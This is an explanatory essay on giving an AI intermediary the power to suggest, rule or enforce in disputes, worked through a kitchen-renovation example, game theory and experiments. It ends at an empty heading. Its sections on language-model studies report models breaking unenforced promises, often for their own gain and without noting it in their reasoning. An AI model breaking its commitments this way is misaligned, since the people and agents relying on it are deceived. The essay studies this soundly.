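# Suggesting, Ruling and Enforcing: How Much Authority to Give an AI Intermediary

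## What can a mediator, an arbitrator and an enforcer each do?

Procedures for settling disputes with the help of a third party differ mainly in how much authority the third party has. A mediator helps the two sides reach their own settlement, an arbitrator issues a ruling that binds them, and an enforcer carries out the outcome even if the loser will not cooperate. The third party can now be an AI system. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of dispute resolution services, offers an AI Arbitrator that drafts rulings in construction disputes.

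### One dispute at five levels

Suppose a builder renovates a kitchen and sends a final bill for $20,000. The homeowner refuses to pay, saying the floor is uneven and the tiles are coming loose. She has a quote of $9,000 from another firm to redo both, while the builder puts the repairs at $2,000. If they never settle, he can sue, and a judge will decide after months of delay and legal fees on both sides. That trial is their fallback, meaning what each side gets if they don't settle.

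In facilitative mediation, a neutral third party helps the sides talk and find their own settlement, without proposing terms. UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission on trade law, drew up a Model Law on mediation that countries can copy into their own statutes. Under it, a mediator has no authority to impose a solution, and either party can end the process by declaring it over. The Model Law covers international commerce, but mediators in other settings usually have the same limited role.

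The mediator in the kitchen case would set an agenda, perhaps the floor first and the money last, and might meet each side alone. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, and 13 used such private meetings. One would ask a party in these meetings whether it could pay what it was offering. The builder might eventually volunteer to re-lay the floor himself in return for most of his bill. The mediator never names a figure, though the choice of what to discuss first may well affect the outcome.

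In evaluative mediation, the third party also assesses the dispute or proposes terms, which either side may refuse. The mediator reads the contract and the repair quote, tells both sides that a court would probably take $6,000 off the bill, and suggests $14,000. The Model Law lets a mediator propose a settlement at any stage, so the same person can switch between facilitation and evaluation during a session, with the same legal powers throughout. Garcia Ayala and colleagues found that mediators in business and small-claims cases were more directive, while those who handled divorces and workplace conflicts kept to facilitation.

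A non-binding recommendation is a proposed settlement that takes effect only if both sides accept it. Fact-finders issue such recommendations after investigating a dispute themselves. Conciliators in many systems also issue them, although UNCITRAL long used "conciliation" as a synonym for mediation. A fact-finder would inspect the floor and write a report, also recommending $14,000. The homeowner could reject this figure as freely as she could reject the mediator's.

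Under the Model Law, the parties generally may not rely on a mediator's proposal in a later trial or arbitration, but a fact-finder's recommendation can be carried into later proceedings. In *Does Fact-Finding Promote Settlement?*, Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2005) point out that the recommendation may foreshadow a later arbitrator's ruling, and they cite a finding that New York changed its policy in 1991 largely to give such recommendations more weight.

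In arbitration, the parties agree in advance that a third party's ruling, called the award, will bind them. If the building contract contains an arbitration clause, the builder can file a claim, and the arbitrator hears both sides and might award him $14,000. The homeowner gave up her right to refuse the award when she signed the contract, perhaps a year before anyone had seen the floor. American courts will set an award aside for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers, but generally not for an honest mistake about the tiles.

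Even so, an award moves no money. The homeowner still has the $14,000 in her bank account, and the builder has a document.

Enforcement closes that gap by making the outcome happen whether or not the losing side cooperates. Usually a court turns the award into a judgment and can then order a bank to pay. Escrow is quicker, because a third party already holds the money or property and releases it when set conditions are met. If the homeowner had paid the $20,000 into escrow before the work began, the escrow holder would now send $14,000 to the builder and return $6,000 to her.

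Escrow also changes who is hurt by delay. At every earlier level the homeowner holds the money, so a stalemate benefits her and hurts the builder. When the money is in escrow, a stalemate hurts them both. If the money is wrongly released, the loser has to go to court to get it back.

| Level | Who frames the issues | Who proposes terms | Who can refuse | Who has the $20,000 | How to undo an error |
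|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitative mediation | The parties, within the mediator's agenda | The parties | Either side | Homeowner | Walk away before signing |
| Evaluative mediation | The parties and the mediator | The mediator as well as the parties | Either side | Homeowner | Refuse the proposal |
| Non-binding recommendation | The fact-finder, from an inquiry | The fact-finder | Either side | Homeowner | Reject it, then argue against it at the next stage |
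| Arbitration | The builder's claim, the homeowner's defence and the contract | Nobody has to; the arbitrator decides | Neither side, after agreeing to arbitrate | Homeowner, until she pays or a court steps in | Ask a court to set the award aside, on narrow grounds |
| Enforcement through escrow | Whoever wrote the release conditions | Nobody | Neither side | Escrow holder | Sue to recover the money |

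### Proposing, deciding, executing and hearing appeals

At least four things vary independently across the rows of the table: who proposes terms, who decides, who executes the decision, and how far someone else can review it on appeal. The rows are therefore not a single scale of increasing power, although they look like one.

*Embracing the Inevitable* (Colorado Lawyer, 2024) describes Family Winner, a divorce program that can only propose a settlement. Each spouse enters the items of property and how much each one matters to them, and the program works out a split. The couple can accept it, or reject it and rank the items still in dispute. An arbitrator can decide a dispute but can't carry out the decision. An ordinary escrow agent holds the money but doesn't propose or decide anything.

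The effect of a proposal also depends on what follows it. Dickinson and Hunnicutt list American public-sector disputes in which fact-finding was often the last formal step, such as those of schoolteachers in Indiana and state employees in Wisconsin. In Kansas and Florida, a legislative body could review or settle a police or firefighters' dispute after the fact-finder had reported. The fact-finder has the same formal power in all these places, but a union in Florida that rejects a recommendation has to consider how legislators will respond.

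Appeal is the easiest of the four to overlook. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, imagines AI adjudicators that issue rulings and release escrow automatically, so they would have a lot of authority both to decide and to execute. The design also includes several ways to appeal. For a small fee, either side could submit more evidence for an automated system to reconsider. For a larger fee, they could bring in human auditors, and as a last resort they could go to court. Forethought says that this is a sketch, and that AI systems struggle with conflicting evidence about what happened in the physical world, which would include evidence about a loose tile.

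A mediator's proposal does not bind anyone, but a signed settlement does, and the Model Law makes it enforceable. *The Singapore Convention on Mediation* (Schnabel, 2018) describes a treaty that gives international commercial settlements a cross-border framework like the one arbitral awards have had since 1958. Under the Model Law's rules for such settlements, a court can refuse enforcement for only a few reasons, which include a serious breach by the mediator without which the party would not have signed, but not a bad bargain. Those rules exclude consumer disputes, so ordinary contract law would govern the homeowner's settlement, but she still could not withdraw merely because she had changed her mind.

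Whether a proposal is binding answers only one of the four questions. A homeowner who signs a settlement for the $14,000 an AI mediator suggested could therefore find a mistake harder to undo than one who loses before an AI adjudicator whose rulings are cheap to appeal.

### Mixed forms

Some procedures combine levels. In one, the same person mediates and then, if the talks fail, arbitrates. The Model Law forbids this unless the parties agree to it, and UNCITRAL (2021), in its Notes on Mediation, reports that many jurisdictions have the same rule. The kitchen dispute shows why. Suppose the homeowner admits in a private meeting that she would pay $16,000 to end the dispute. The mediator must keep this confidential, but he will still know it when he writes the award a week later. And if he proposes $14,000 during the mediation, the homeowner will take it as a forecast of the award, because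 he will soon have the power to impose that amount.

An AI could in principle keep the two roles apart by using one instance to mediate and a fresh one, without access to the private conversations, to rule. The parties would have to trust that the separation was real. If both instances run on the same model, the parties may still be able to predict the ruling from the mediator's suggestion.

Other rulings bind only one side. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against banks and insurers. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's final decision, the firm must comply, but a customer who rejects it can still go to court. A builders' trade association could run a similar scheme for its members. The homeowner could then treat a ruling of $14,000 as a recommendation, but if the homeowner accepted it, it would bind the builder as an award.

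A third arrangement makes the ruling provisionally binding. Under a British statute of 1996, either party to most commercial construction contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The statute doesn't cover contracts with homeowners who live in the property, though the parties can write adjudication in. The loser has to comply at once but can reopen the whole dispute in court or in arbitration if a second hearing seems worth the cost.

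### Why researchers want AI intermediaries

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to make each other better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), an early agenda for the field, takes up an argument from political science that when rational parties fail to cooperate, the cause is a problem of either information or commitment.

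The kitchen dispute has both problems. The builder would take less than $20,000 but will not say so, and the homeowner may be exaggerating the repairs needed. Suppose they still agree that he will re-lay the floor and she will then pay him $17,000. He may worry that she will find a new complaint once the floor is done, and if she pays first instead, she may worry that he will never come back.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI could help with the information problem by serving as a "trustworthy mediator" and by helping to design procedures that reward honesty. For the commitment problem, they suggest commitment devices, which are arrangements that compel people to do what they promised. Their examples include arbitration, automated contracts, enforcement and handing the decision to a trusted third party. Their agenda therefore includes uses for AI with very little authority and with a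 great deal of it. A mediator who only makes suggestions helps much more with the information problem than with the commitment problem.

Forethought's sketches develop the information side by describing a neutral system that hears each party's limits, keeps them private, and searches for a deal that both would welcome. They also note that impossibility theorems imply a party will sometimes gain by misleading such a system, however good it is.

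More recent work covers AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of different owners. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 post by Tewolde, reports on *CoopEval*, a study in which six language models played games in which each player could gain by acting selfishly at the others' expense. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.072 without intervention, 0.695 with mediation, and 0.801 with contracts that made payments depend on each player's actions.

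These numbers are a strong argument for some kind of intermediary, but "mediation" has a special meaning in this branch of game theory. Players may hand their decision to a third party, which picks their actions depending on who else has done the same. Each player is free to stay out, but one who opts in gives up the choice of action altogether. This is closer to arbitration in which the arbitrator also carries out the ruling than to what a mediator does in a kitchen dispute, so the 0.695 is not evidence that suggestions alone would have worked.

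In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with Google DeepMind and others, issued a call for research, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offering grants of up to $1 million. The topics include infrastructure for trustworthy dealings between agents. But in one of the papers behind the call, the British government's research agency ARIA looks forward to agents that make secure contracts without an intermediary.

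For people who want an AI intermediary, an obvious precaution is to let it suggest but never rule. The reasoning is that people stay in control as long as the AI's proposals do not bind them. UNCITRAL's Notes similarly say that the parties to a human mediation "retain full control of their participation" and are usually free to choose the mediator, develop their own solutions and leave at any time.

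That statement is about taking part, however, while the claim about AI is about outcomes. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The homeowner clearly has formal authority, because she may turn down the $14,000. Her real authority depends on what she would do if an AI proposed that figure, and on what she would lose by refusing it.

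## When can a suggestion achieve as much as an enforced ruling?

Game theorists who study suggestions assume that each party follows one only when doing so is in its own interest, not out of trust in the mediator, politeness or fatigue. Under that assumption, a suggestion is worthless in some disputes and as good as an arbitrator's ruling in others, depending mainly on whether the parties have trouble keeping a deal or finding one.

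### When breaking the deal always pays

Take the deal in which the builder re-lays the floor and the homeowner pays him $17,000. Suppose he can do the work properly or cheaply, she can pay in full or stop the cheque, and each has to choose before seeing what the other did. In game theory, doing your part is called cooperating and cheating is called defecting. If both cooperate, each gains 3. If both defect, each gains 1. If only one defects, the defector gains 5 and the other gets nothing.

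This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against someone who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against someone who defects. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Now a mediator privately recommends a move to each side. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Aumann worked out when players have reason to follow such recommendations. In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best by following the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. If the builder is told to cooperate and believes that the homeowner will cooperate with probability x, he earns 3x on average by obeying and 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, by disobeying. Disobeying therefore earns him 1 + x more, which is at least 1.

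The mediator may be able to change x, for example by telling the builder that the homeowner is sure to pay. But no value of x makes it worthwhile for the builder to obey. The only advice both sides would follow is to defect, which they would do without a mediator. For this reason, *CoopEval*, the study of language models in such games, excludes recommending mediators and non-binding talk between the players from its experiments.

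The suggestion fails because of the payoffs, and a small change to them can make it work. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) builds several games from the same four payoffs, changing only which outcome earns which payoff. In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate earn 5 each, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 3. A recommendation to cooperate works in this game because a player who expects the other to follow it earns more by following it too.

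In another game, called snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst result, with 0 for each player, and a player who gives way to a defector gets 1. A mediator can toss a coin and tell one side to give way. That side would rather have 1 than 0, and the other side is happy with 5, so both comply. Both games already have outcomes that the parties would stick to, and the mediator only helps them pick one, partly by making it a focal point. The prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative outcome that the parties would stick to.

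### Handing over the move, or a deposit

The mediators in *CoopEval* play for anyone who hands over their move. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) developed the theory behind them, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) explains it with a prisoner's dilemma. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but if only one delegates, it will defect for that player.

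| Your choice | Your gain if the other cooperates | If the other defects | If the other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating earns the same as defecting in the first two columns, and 3 instead of 1 in the last, where the other player has also delegated. You therefore never do worse by delegating than by defecting. The second half of the rule matters as much as the first, because a mediator that cooperated for everyone who delegated would leave a lone delegator with 0 against a defector, and nobody would want to be the first to delegate.

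This works where a recommendation failed because a player who has delegated can't promise to cooperate and then cheat. But the bad outcome is still possible. If you are certain that the other player will defect without using the mediator, delegating gets you the same payoff of 1 as defecting, so two players who both expect this may never delegate.

Carrying out the threat against those who stay out doesn't hurt a lone delegator here, because defecting is his best move anyway. In larger groups, it can hurt the delegators badly. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of diners choosing restaurants with limited seats. A mediator that punishes the one diner who won't delegate sends everyone else to his restaurant, where most of them also go hungry. The paper instead proposes a mediator that changes the delegators' choices only in ways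 that leave none of them worse off.

A deposit solves the dilemma without anyone playing on the parties' behalf. Suppose each side hands a sum d to a stakeholder and forfeits it by defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − d and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better once d is above 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 − d and cooperating earns 0, so a deposit above 1 is enough. With a deposit of 2.50, each side does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A deposit of 1.50 would still leave each side tempted to defect if it expected the other to cooperate.

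*M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social tests for language-model agents, includes a contract task in which each side posts a deposit of 2 and loses it if it breaks the contract. With the payoffs used here, a side would get the same payoff from breaking the contract as from keeping it.

The stakeholder has to hold the money and find out whether the builder laid the floor properly, and finding out may be the hardest part of the job. It doesn't need to recommend terms or judge what is fair.

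### When the parties hide their strength

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator who has no power of enforcement with an arbitrator whose rulings bind. It finds that the best mediator prevents war exactly as often as the arbitrator. The paper is about states, but it notes that economists also blame hidden information for costly trials and strikes.

The argument can be illustrated with the numbers that *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) later used to test it. Two sides dispute 100. Fighting would destroy 30 and leave 70. Each side is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and knows only its own strength. Two sides of equal strength would get 35 each from a fight, while a strong side would take all 70 from a weak one.

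A weak side would always prefer an equal split to a fight, but a strong side would rather fight, because it would win 70 half the time and 35 the other half, an average of 52.5. If a mediator proposes 50–50 to everyone, strong sides refuse and fight.

If the mediator asks each side how strong it is and gives strong sides more, a weak side has a reason to bluff. The mediator has to make bluffing risky, and the only punishment available is to walk away and let the parties fight.

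In the optimal scheme, each side privately reports its strength to the mediator, who then follows a fixed rule. The table compares the results of this rule with the best an arbitrator could do and the best the two sides could do by honestly telling each other their strength. The figures follow from the formulas in *Mediation and Peace*.

| Reports | Mediator proposes | Arbitrator imposes | Direct talks lead to |
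|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 | 62.5–37.5 | 70–30 |
| Both strong | 50–50 half the time, otherwise nothing | 50–50 half the time, otherwise nothing | 50–50 one time in five, otherwise a fight |
| Chance of peace | 87.5% | 87.5% | 80% |

A weak side can either tell the mediator the truth or bluff. If it tells the truth, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, which is 43.75 overall. If it bluffs, it gets an average of 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and loses a fight the other half, for an average of 25. The overall average is again 43.75, so the weak side gains nothing by bluffing and may as well be honest.

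A strong side accepts an offer of 70. If the mediator instead proposes 50–50, the opponent may also be strong, or may be weak without the mediator having revealed it. Under the mediator's rule, the opponent is then strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting would bring 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, so the strong side has no reason to refuse the proposal.

The arbitrator gives a strong side 62.5 against a weak one. That ruling must be enforced, because the strong side can work out from the award that its opponent is weak, and would then rather fight for 70. The mediator instead uses a gamble between 70 and 50 with the same average, and sets the odds so that the strong side willingly accepts either result.

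Direct talks can't do this. Once a weak side admits its weakness, its opponent insists on 70. The weak side then loses more by being honest and is more tempted to bluff. To keep weak sides honest, more of the meetings between two sides that both claim to be strong have to end in a fight, which is why peace is 7.5 percentage points less likely.

This also raises an early problem for the claim that people stay in control as long as an AI's proposals do not bind them. Three times in seven, a strong side that accepts 50 could have had 70 by refusing. Nobody forces it to accept, but it does so because the mediator knows something it does not, and the scheme works only if the mediator withholds that information.

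### What the equality depends on

Confidentiality is the first requirement. A mediator who holds all discussions openly, or who explains why she recommends an equal split, reveals to one side that the other is weak. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the common demand that AI systems give reasons for what they propose.

Secrecy helps only when strong sides are fairly common. If just one side in three is strong, a strong side offered 50 would fight, suspecting that its opponent is weak, so the mediator gains nothing by hiding the opponent's weakness. The best scheme then proposes 70–30 to three-quarters of the unequal pairs and leaves the rest to fight, along with every pair in which both sides claim strength. Peace follows in about 78% of disputes, whether the parties use a mediator, an arbitrator or direct talks. This is lower than before, even though fewer sides are strong, because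 weak sides are more tempted to bluff when most opponents are weak.

The mediator must also be able to commit to walking away. When both sides report strength, she has to abandon half the cases, even though both sides would then rather take 50 than fight for 35. If she keeps trying for a settlement instead, the threat of abandonment no longer keeps weak sides honest. Hörner and colleagues find that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Arbitration without it does even worse, because no scheme exists that both sides would agree to enter. A computer program with a published rule may be better able to walk away than a human whose reputation depends on settlements.

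The arbitrator in the model is limited too, because she can bind the parties only if they agree to take part, and they already know how strong they are when they decide. A strong side that can get 52.5 by fighting will not enter an arbitration that offers less. If she could force them to take part, she could impose a 50–50 split on everyone and no one would fight.

Parties who sign up before they know their own strength could agree to the same thing. The homeowner did roughly this when she accepted an arbitration clause before anyone had seen the floor. So the best mediator does as well as an arbitrator the parties choose after the dispute begins, but could do worse than arbitration under a clause in the building contract.

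What a mediator can achieve also depends on what each side keeps secret. In *Mediation and Peace*, the secret is each side's strength, which affects what both would get from a fight. As Casella and colleagues note, Fey and Ramsay (2010) found that a mediator could not improve on direct talks in a similar model where each side's secret was its own cost of fighting.

In *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani (2009) study a setting where only one side has private information and the other makes a decision based on its advice. For example, a surveyor might want a bigger job than the homeowner needs. They find that direct talks do as well as mediation only when the two sides' interests are fairly close. When interests are further apart, a mediator helps by adding noise to what the informed side reports. But an arbitrator who can hold the homeowner to a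 decision does better still, so the equality between suggesting and ruling does not hold even in a closely related model by two of the same economists.

### What happened when people played the game

Casella and colleagues ran the game in a laboratory at Columbia University, with 12 sessions of 12 participants each, mostly students. The participants played for money in anonymous pairs that changed every round. In some rounds they sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In others they sent private messages to a computer mediator that followed the optimal rule, which was displayed on a screen throughout. In a third set of rounds, another participant served as mediator, with no fixed rule.

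| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of players strong: weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Half of players strong: peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| A third of players strong: weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| A third of players strong: peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

As the theory predicted, weak players were more willing to admit their weakness to a confidential computer, and were about twice as likely to do so as to their opponent. But this honesty did not lead to more peace. The computer did about as well as direct talks, and the human mediators did slightly but significantly worse.

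Some of the shortfall came from the weak players who still bluffed. The computer treated their claims as true and, as its rule required, abandoned many disputes that could have been settled. More surprisingly, when half of all players were strong, the strong players who had reported truthfully rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

The optimal rule leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting, so it has no margin for error. If one weak player in ten bluffs, a strong player who sees a 50–50 proposal should think it slightly more likely that the opponent is weak. Fighting is then worth about 50.3, which makes it slightly better than accepting.

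Refusal also encourages more refusal. Accepting makes a difference only when the opponent accepts too. If other strong players are refusing, the opponents who accept are weak, and a strong player does better to fight them. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying, however rare, makes refusal the best choice for every strong player who has reported truthfully. If all strong players refused 50–50 splits, the rate of peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56%, even if everyone else were honest. In fact, the strong participants accepted just under 60% of these proposals, more than strict self-interest would have led them to accept.

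When only a third of players were strong, the computer hid nothing under the optimal rule, yet peace was still much less common than it could have been. Many strong players lied about their strength and then rejected whatever the computer proposed. This gave them the same expected payoff as honesty, but left their opponents much worse off.

The experiment counts against this particular scheme, which works only if nearly everybody is honest and expects others to be. It is weaker evidence about mediation in general, because the computer could not talk to anyone, ask about a loose tile or suggest that the builder come back in the spring. Casella and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues (2019) that used a simpler scheme, with only one informed side, and found more honesty and moderate gains.

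### Learning programs and language models

Experimenters can also test this with AI agents, giving the third party as much power as they like. Ivanov and colleagues trained simple programs that learn by trial and error, together with a mediator that learned its own rule. In a prisoner's dilemma without the mediator, the programs cooperated less than 1% of the time. With the mediator, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate for both programs when both had delegated.

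Larger groups brought a new problem, free-riding. Suppose three neighbours can each pay into a shared project that doubles the money and divides it equally among all three. If the mediator always contributes for its members once two have joined, the third neighbour does best by staying out and still taking a share. Contributing only three-quarters of the time when someone is missing just removes the advantage of staying out. With ten players, a mediator that did not account for free-riding achieved almost none of the possible gain, while one trained to deter it achieved 83%.

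Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a player's delegation lasted. In a repeated version with three players, the simpler mediator achieved 15% of the possible gain when players could leave at every step and 96% when each delegation lasted ten steps. Giving the mediator this extra authority helped more than giving it a better rule, which achieved only 48% when players could leave at every step.

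Language models face a harder task in *CoopEval*, because the agents have to design the mediator themselves. Each agent proposes a rule, the agents vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator. Cooperation scores under mediation averaged 0.695 but varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each scored about 0.86, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

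In a simulation where users gradually switched to the better-performing models, cooperation reached 1.0 under mediation and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. The theory describes agents that pursue their own interests competently, and the models that did so matched it most closely.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would keep promises that nothing enforced. The experimenters assigned the models public announcements of what they would do, then let them choose privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, though they might have done so less often if they had made the promises themselves. Some of the broken promises did the group no harm, but most served the model's own interest, and in most cases the model's written reasoning showed no awareness that it was breaking a promise.

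Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared promises with enforced contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model had to cross a small board. Each move required a chip matching the square's colour, and often one or both agents lacked the colours they needed. An agent could promise to supply chips for some of its partner's later moves. Agents broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small Qwen-3-30B.

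The experimenters then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. A separate model turned the deal into a list of squares and payments, both agents approved it, and software made the payments automatically. The agents' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Most of the gain went to the weaker agent. On boards where only one agent needed help, that agent's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger agent's did not change significantly.

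The effect of a contract depended on its form. When the agents needed each other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. With a contract in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted at each move, they did so only 46% of the time. The agents agreed to similar help under both contracts, but they relied too much on the ordinary-language one and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

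In a third version, the agents traded shares of their final points. On the boards where one agent was stronger, 39% of games ended with a contract that gave only one side anything, and the software enforced these contracts like any others.

These studies used models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may break promises more or less often. None of the studies tested a mediator that only recommends, so the prediction that it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma still rests on the arithmetic. But that arithmetic is simple, and the broken promises are consistent with it.

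### Which disputes need enforcement

A suggestion can be enough when each side prefers the proposed terms to its fallback, given what it knows, and neither would gain by going back on them later. The kitchen dispute meets these conditions if the homeowner pays $14,000 on the spot and the builder signs away the rest of his bill, because neither then has anything left to do that would need enforcing.

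If the builder re-lays the floor first and she pays afterwards, the commitment problem returns, because she gains $17,000 by not paying. Even if a mediator has found the perfect figure, the builder needs a court, a deposit or a third party who already holds the money to make sure he receives it. A longer gap between one side's performance and the other's leaves more to enforce.

A continuing relationship can sometimes take the place of enforcement. A builder who expects to redo the bathroom next year has a reason to do the floor well. In *CoopEval*, repeated play with the same partner raised cooperation among the language models to 0.587 without any third party. Reputation worked less well, with cooperation reaching only 0.321 when partners changed every round and agents could see one another's records, and 0.227 when those records were more detailed. Many transactions between AI agents are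 one-time deals between strangers, who can't rely on a continuing relationship or on reputation.

Enforcement is also necessary when the right settlement would leave one side worse off than its fallback. Suppose the homeowner owes $14,000 by any fair reading of the contract, but expects that the builder will run out of money for lawyers and accept $8,000. If she cares only about the money, no honest suggestion of $14,000 will persuade her. A mediator could only recommend something nearer to $8,000, which both sides might freely accept.

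## How can a proposal that either side may refuse still shape the settlement?

The homeowner can refuse the mediator's $14,000 proposal, but to use that right well she needs some idea of what a proper floor looks like and what a judge would award. If she has neither, she may have no better reason to refuse the figure than to accept it.

### Approving what you cannot check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, a boss has the formal authority to reverse anything her subordinate proposes. When he knows much more than she does and their interests are not too far apart, she does best to approve his proposals, because a choice she made on her own might be worse. He then has real authority, though she could overrule him at any time.

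Suppose the builder has agreed to pay for repairs, and the homeowner has to choose one of three ways to fix the floor. One is worth $3,000 to her, another is harmless but worth nothing, and the third would trap damp under the tiles and cost her $10,000. She can't tell which is which, but a surveyor can, and he recommends one. He would never recommend the damaging method, but he prefers whichever of the other two gives him less work. 70% of the time, that is the one worth $3,000 to her.

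She would lose about $2,300 on average if she chose at random, and gain nothing if she did nothing. If she follows the surveyor, she gains an average of $2,100, which is 70% of $3,000. She should therefore approve whatever he recommends, even though three times in ten his recommendation will gain her nothing.

She could also try to learn about floors. If she has a 20% chance of working out which method is which, she will overrule the surveyor only when she succeeds and he has recommended the harmless method. This happens 6% of the time, so she approves 94% of his recommendations. If she always understood the methods, she would approve only 70%. She has the same right to refuse in every case, but she approves most often when she cannot tell the methods apart.

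According to Aghion and Tirole, the subordinate gains even more real authority when the boss is overloaded and has little time to look into each decision, or when a decision is so urgent that there may be no time at all. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, for example, usually have to approve it. A mediator who says that an offer expires at five o'clock gains authority in the same way.

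Some loss of control may be worth accepting. In the model, a subordinate who expects his proposals to be accepted works harder to find good ones, so a homeowner who checks everything herself might get less careful work from her surveyor.

However, a mediator has to satisfy two people who want opposite things on price. If the builder knows what the work is worth and the homeowner doesn't, he will reject any figure that is too low, but she may well accept one that is too high. When only one side can check the proposals, a mediator who wants settlements has a reason to let the figures shift in that side's favour.

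### Focal points and anchors

A suggestion can also matter when both sides know as much as the mediator. Suppose the builder would take anything above $12,000 and the homeowner would pay anything up to $16,000. Both would rather settle anywhere in that range than go to trial, but each is holding out for a larger share of the $4,000 difference.

If the mediator then names $14,000, the builder may decide that the homeowner won't go much higher, and she may decide that he won't go much lower. The figure has become a focal point, a concept the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1950s. A suggestion of $13,000 might have worked just as well, leaving the builder with $1,000 less. A figure becomes a focal point only if each side knows that the other has heard it, so a mediator who gives each side a different number in private doesn't create one.

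Anchoring is a psychological effect that can occur in one person alone. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just heard, even if it is irrelevant. A homeowner who hears $14,000 may make a higher offer than she would after hearing $12,500, whether or not the builder has heard either figure. Following an anchor is a mistake, unlike following a focal point, which can be a sensible response to what the other side is likely to do.

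### When a suggestion changes the fallback

Suppose an arbitrator would award the builder $13,000 on average without a recommendation, but gives a fact-finder's recommendation 80% of the weight in his award. A recommendation of $14,000 then makes the expected award $13,800, and a recommendation of $16,000 makes it $15,400. If the two sides don't settle, the homeowner can therefore expect to pay $1,600 more under the higher recommendation. If she raises her offer by that much, she is acting in her own interest.

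The weight a recommendation carries can change over time. Dickinson and Hunnicutt mention a 1969 prediction that New York's legislative bodies would learn to ignore fact-finders' recommendations. A 1994 study found that this had happened in at least some parts of government.

A recommendation that carries weight also makes the award easier to predict, which could discourage settlement. People who dislike risk will give up some money to avoid an uncertain ruling, and in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's model, that amount is proportional to the variance of the award. If the recommendation has 20% of the weight and the arbitrator's own view has 80%, the variance falls to 0.8 squared, or 64%, of what it was. If the recommendation has 80% of the weight, the variance falls to 4%.

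If both sides have the same expectations about the award, the range of settlements they both prefer to arbitration shrinks in proportion. A $2,000 range would narrow to $1,280 in the first case and $80 in the second. In 1979, the economists Henry Farber and Harry Katz argued that a narrower range would lead to fewer settlements. But IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* points out that uncertainty can also prevent settlement, because it allows unrealistic hopes.

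### What it costs to say no

The homeowner may also accept a suggestion she thinks is wrong because refusing costs too much. If she expects to be ordered to pay $12,000 after spending $3,000 on lawyers, paying $14,000 now saves her $1,000. In bargaining experiments, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found that people reached fewer impasses when an impasse cost them more money or when its outcome was more uncertain.

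Being made to negotiate may itself affect the settlement. *Pretrial settlement and coercion* (Lambert, Peterle and Tisserand, 2019) found that players who had to bargain before a judgment made more concessions and reached more equal agreements than those who bargained by choice.

The law can also treat a party's silence as acceptance. Swiss conciliation authorities can send both sides a proposed decision, which becomes binding under the country's civil procedure code unless either side rejects it within 20 days. GGI's *Mandatory conciliation in Switzerland* describes a 2025 reform that raised the limit for such proposals in money disputes from 5,000 to 10,000 Swiss francs. In disputes worth 2,000 francs or less, the claimant can ask the same authority for a binding ruling, so a defendant who rejects its proposal in such a dispute may then receive its ruling.

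### How to measure a suggestion's influence

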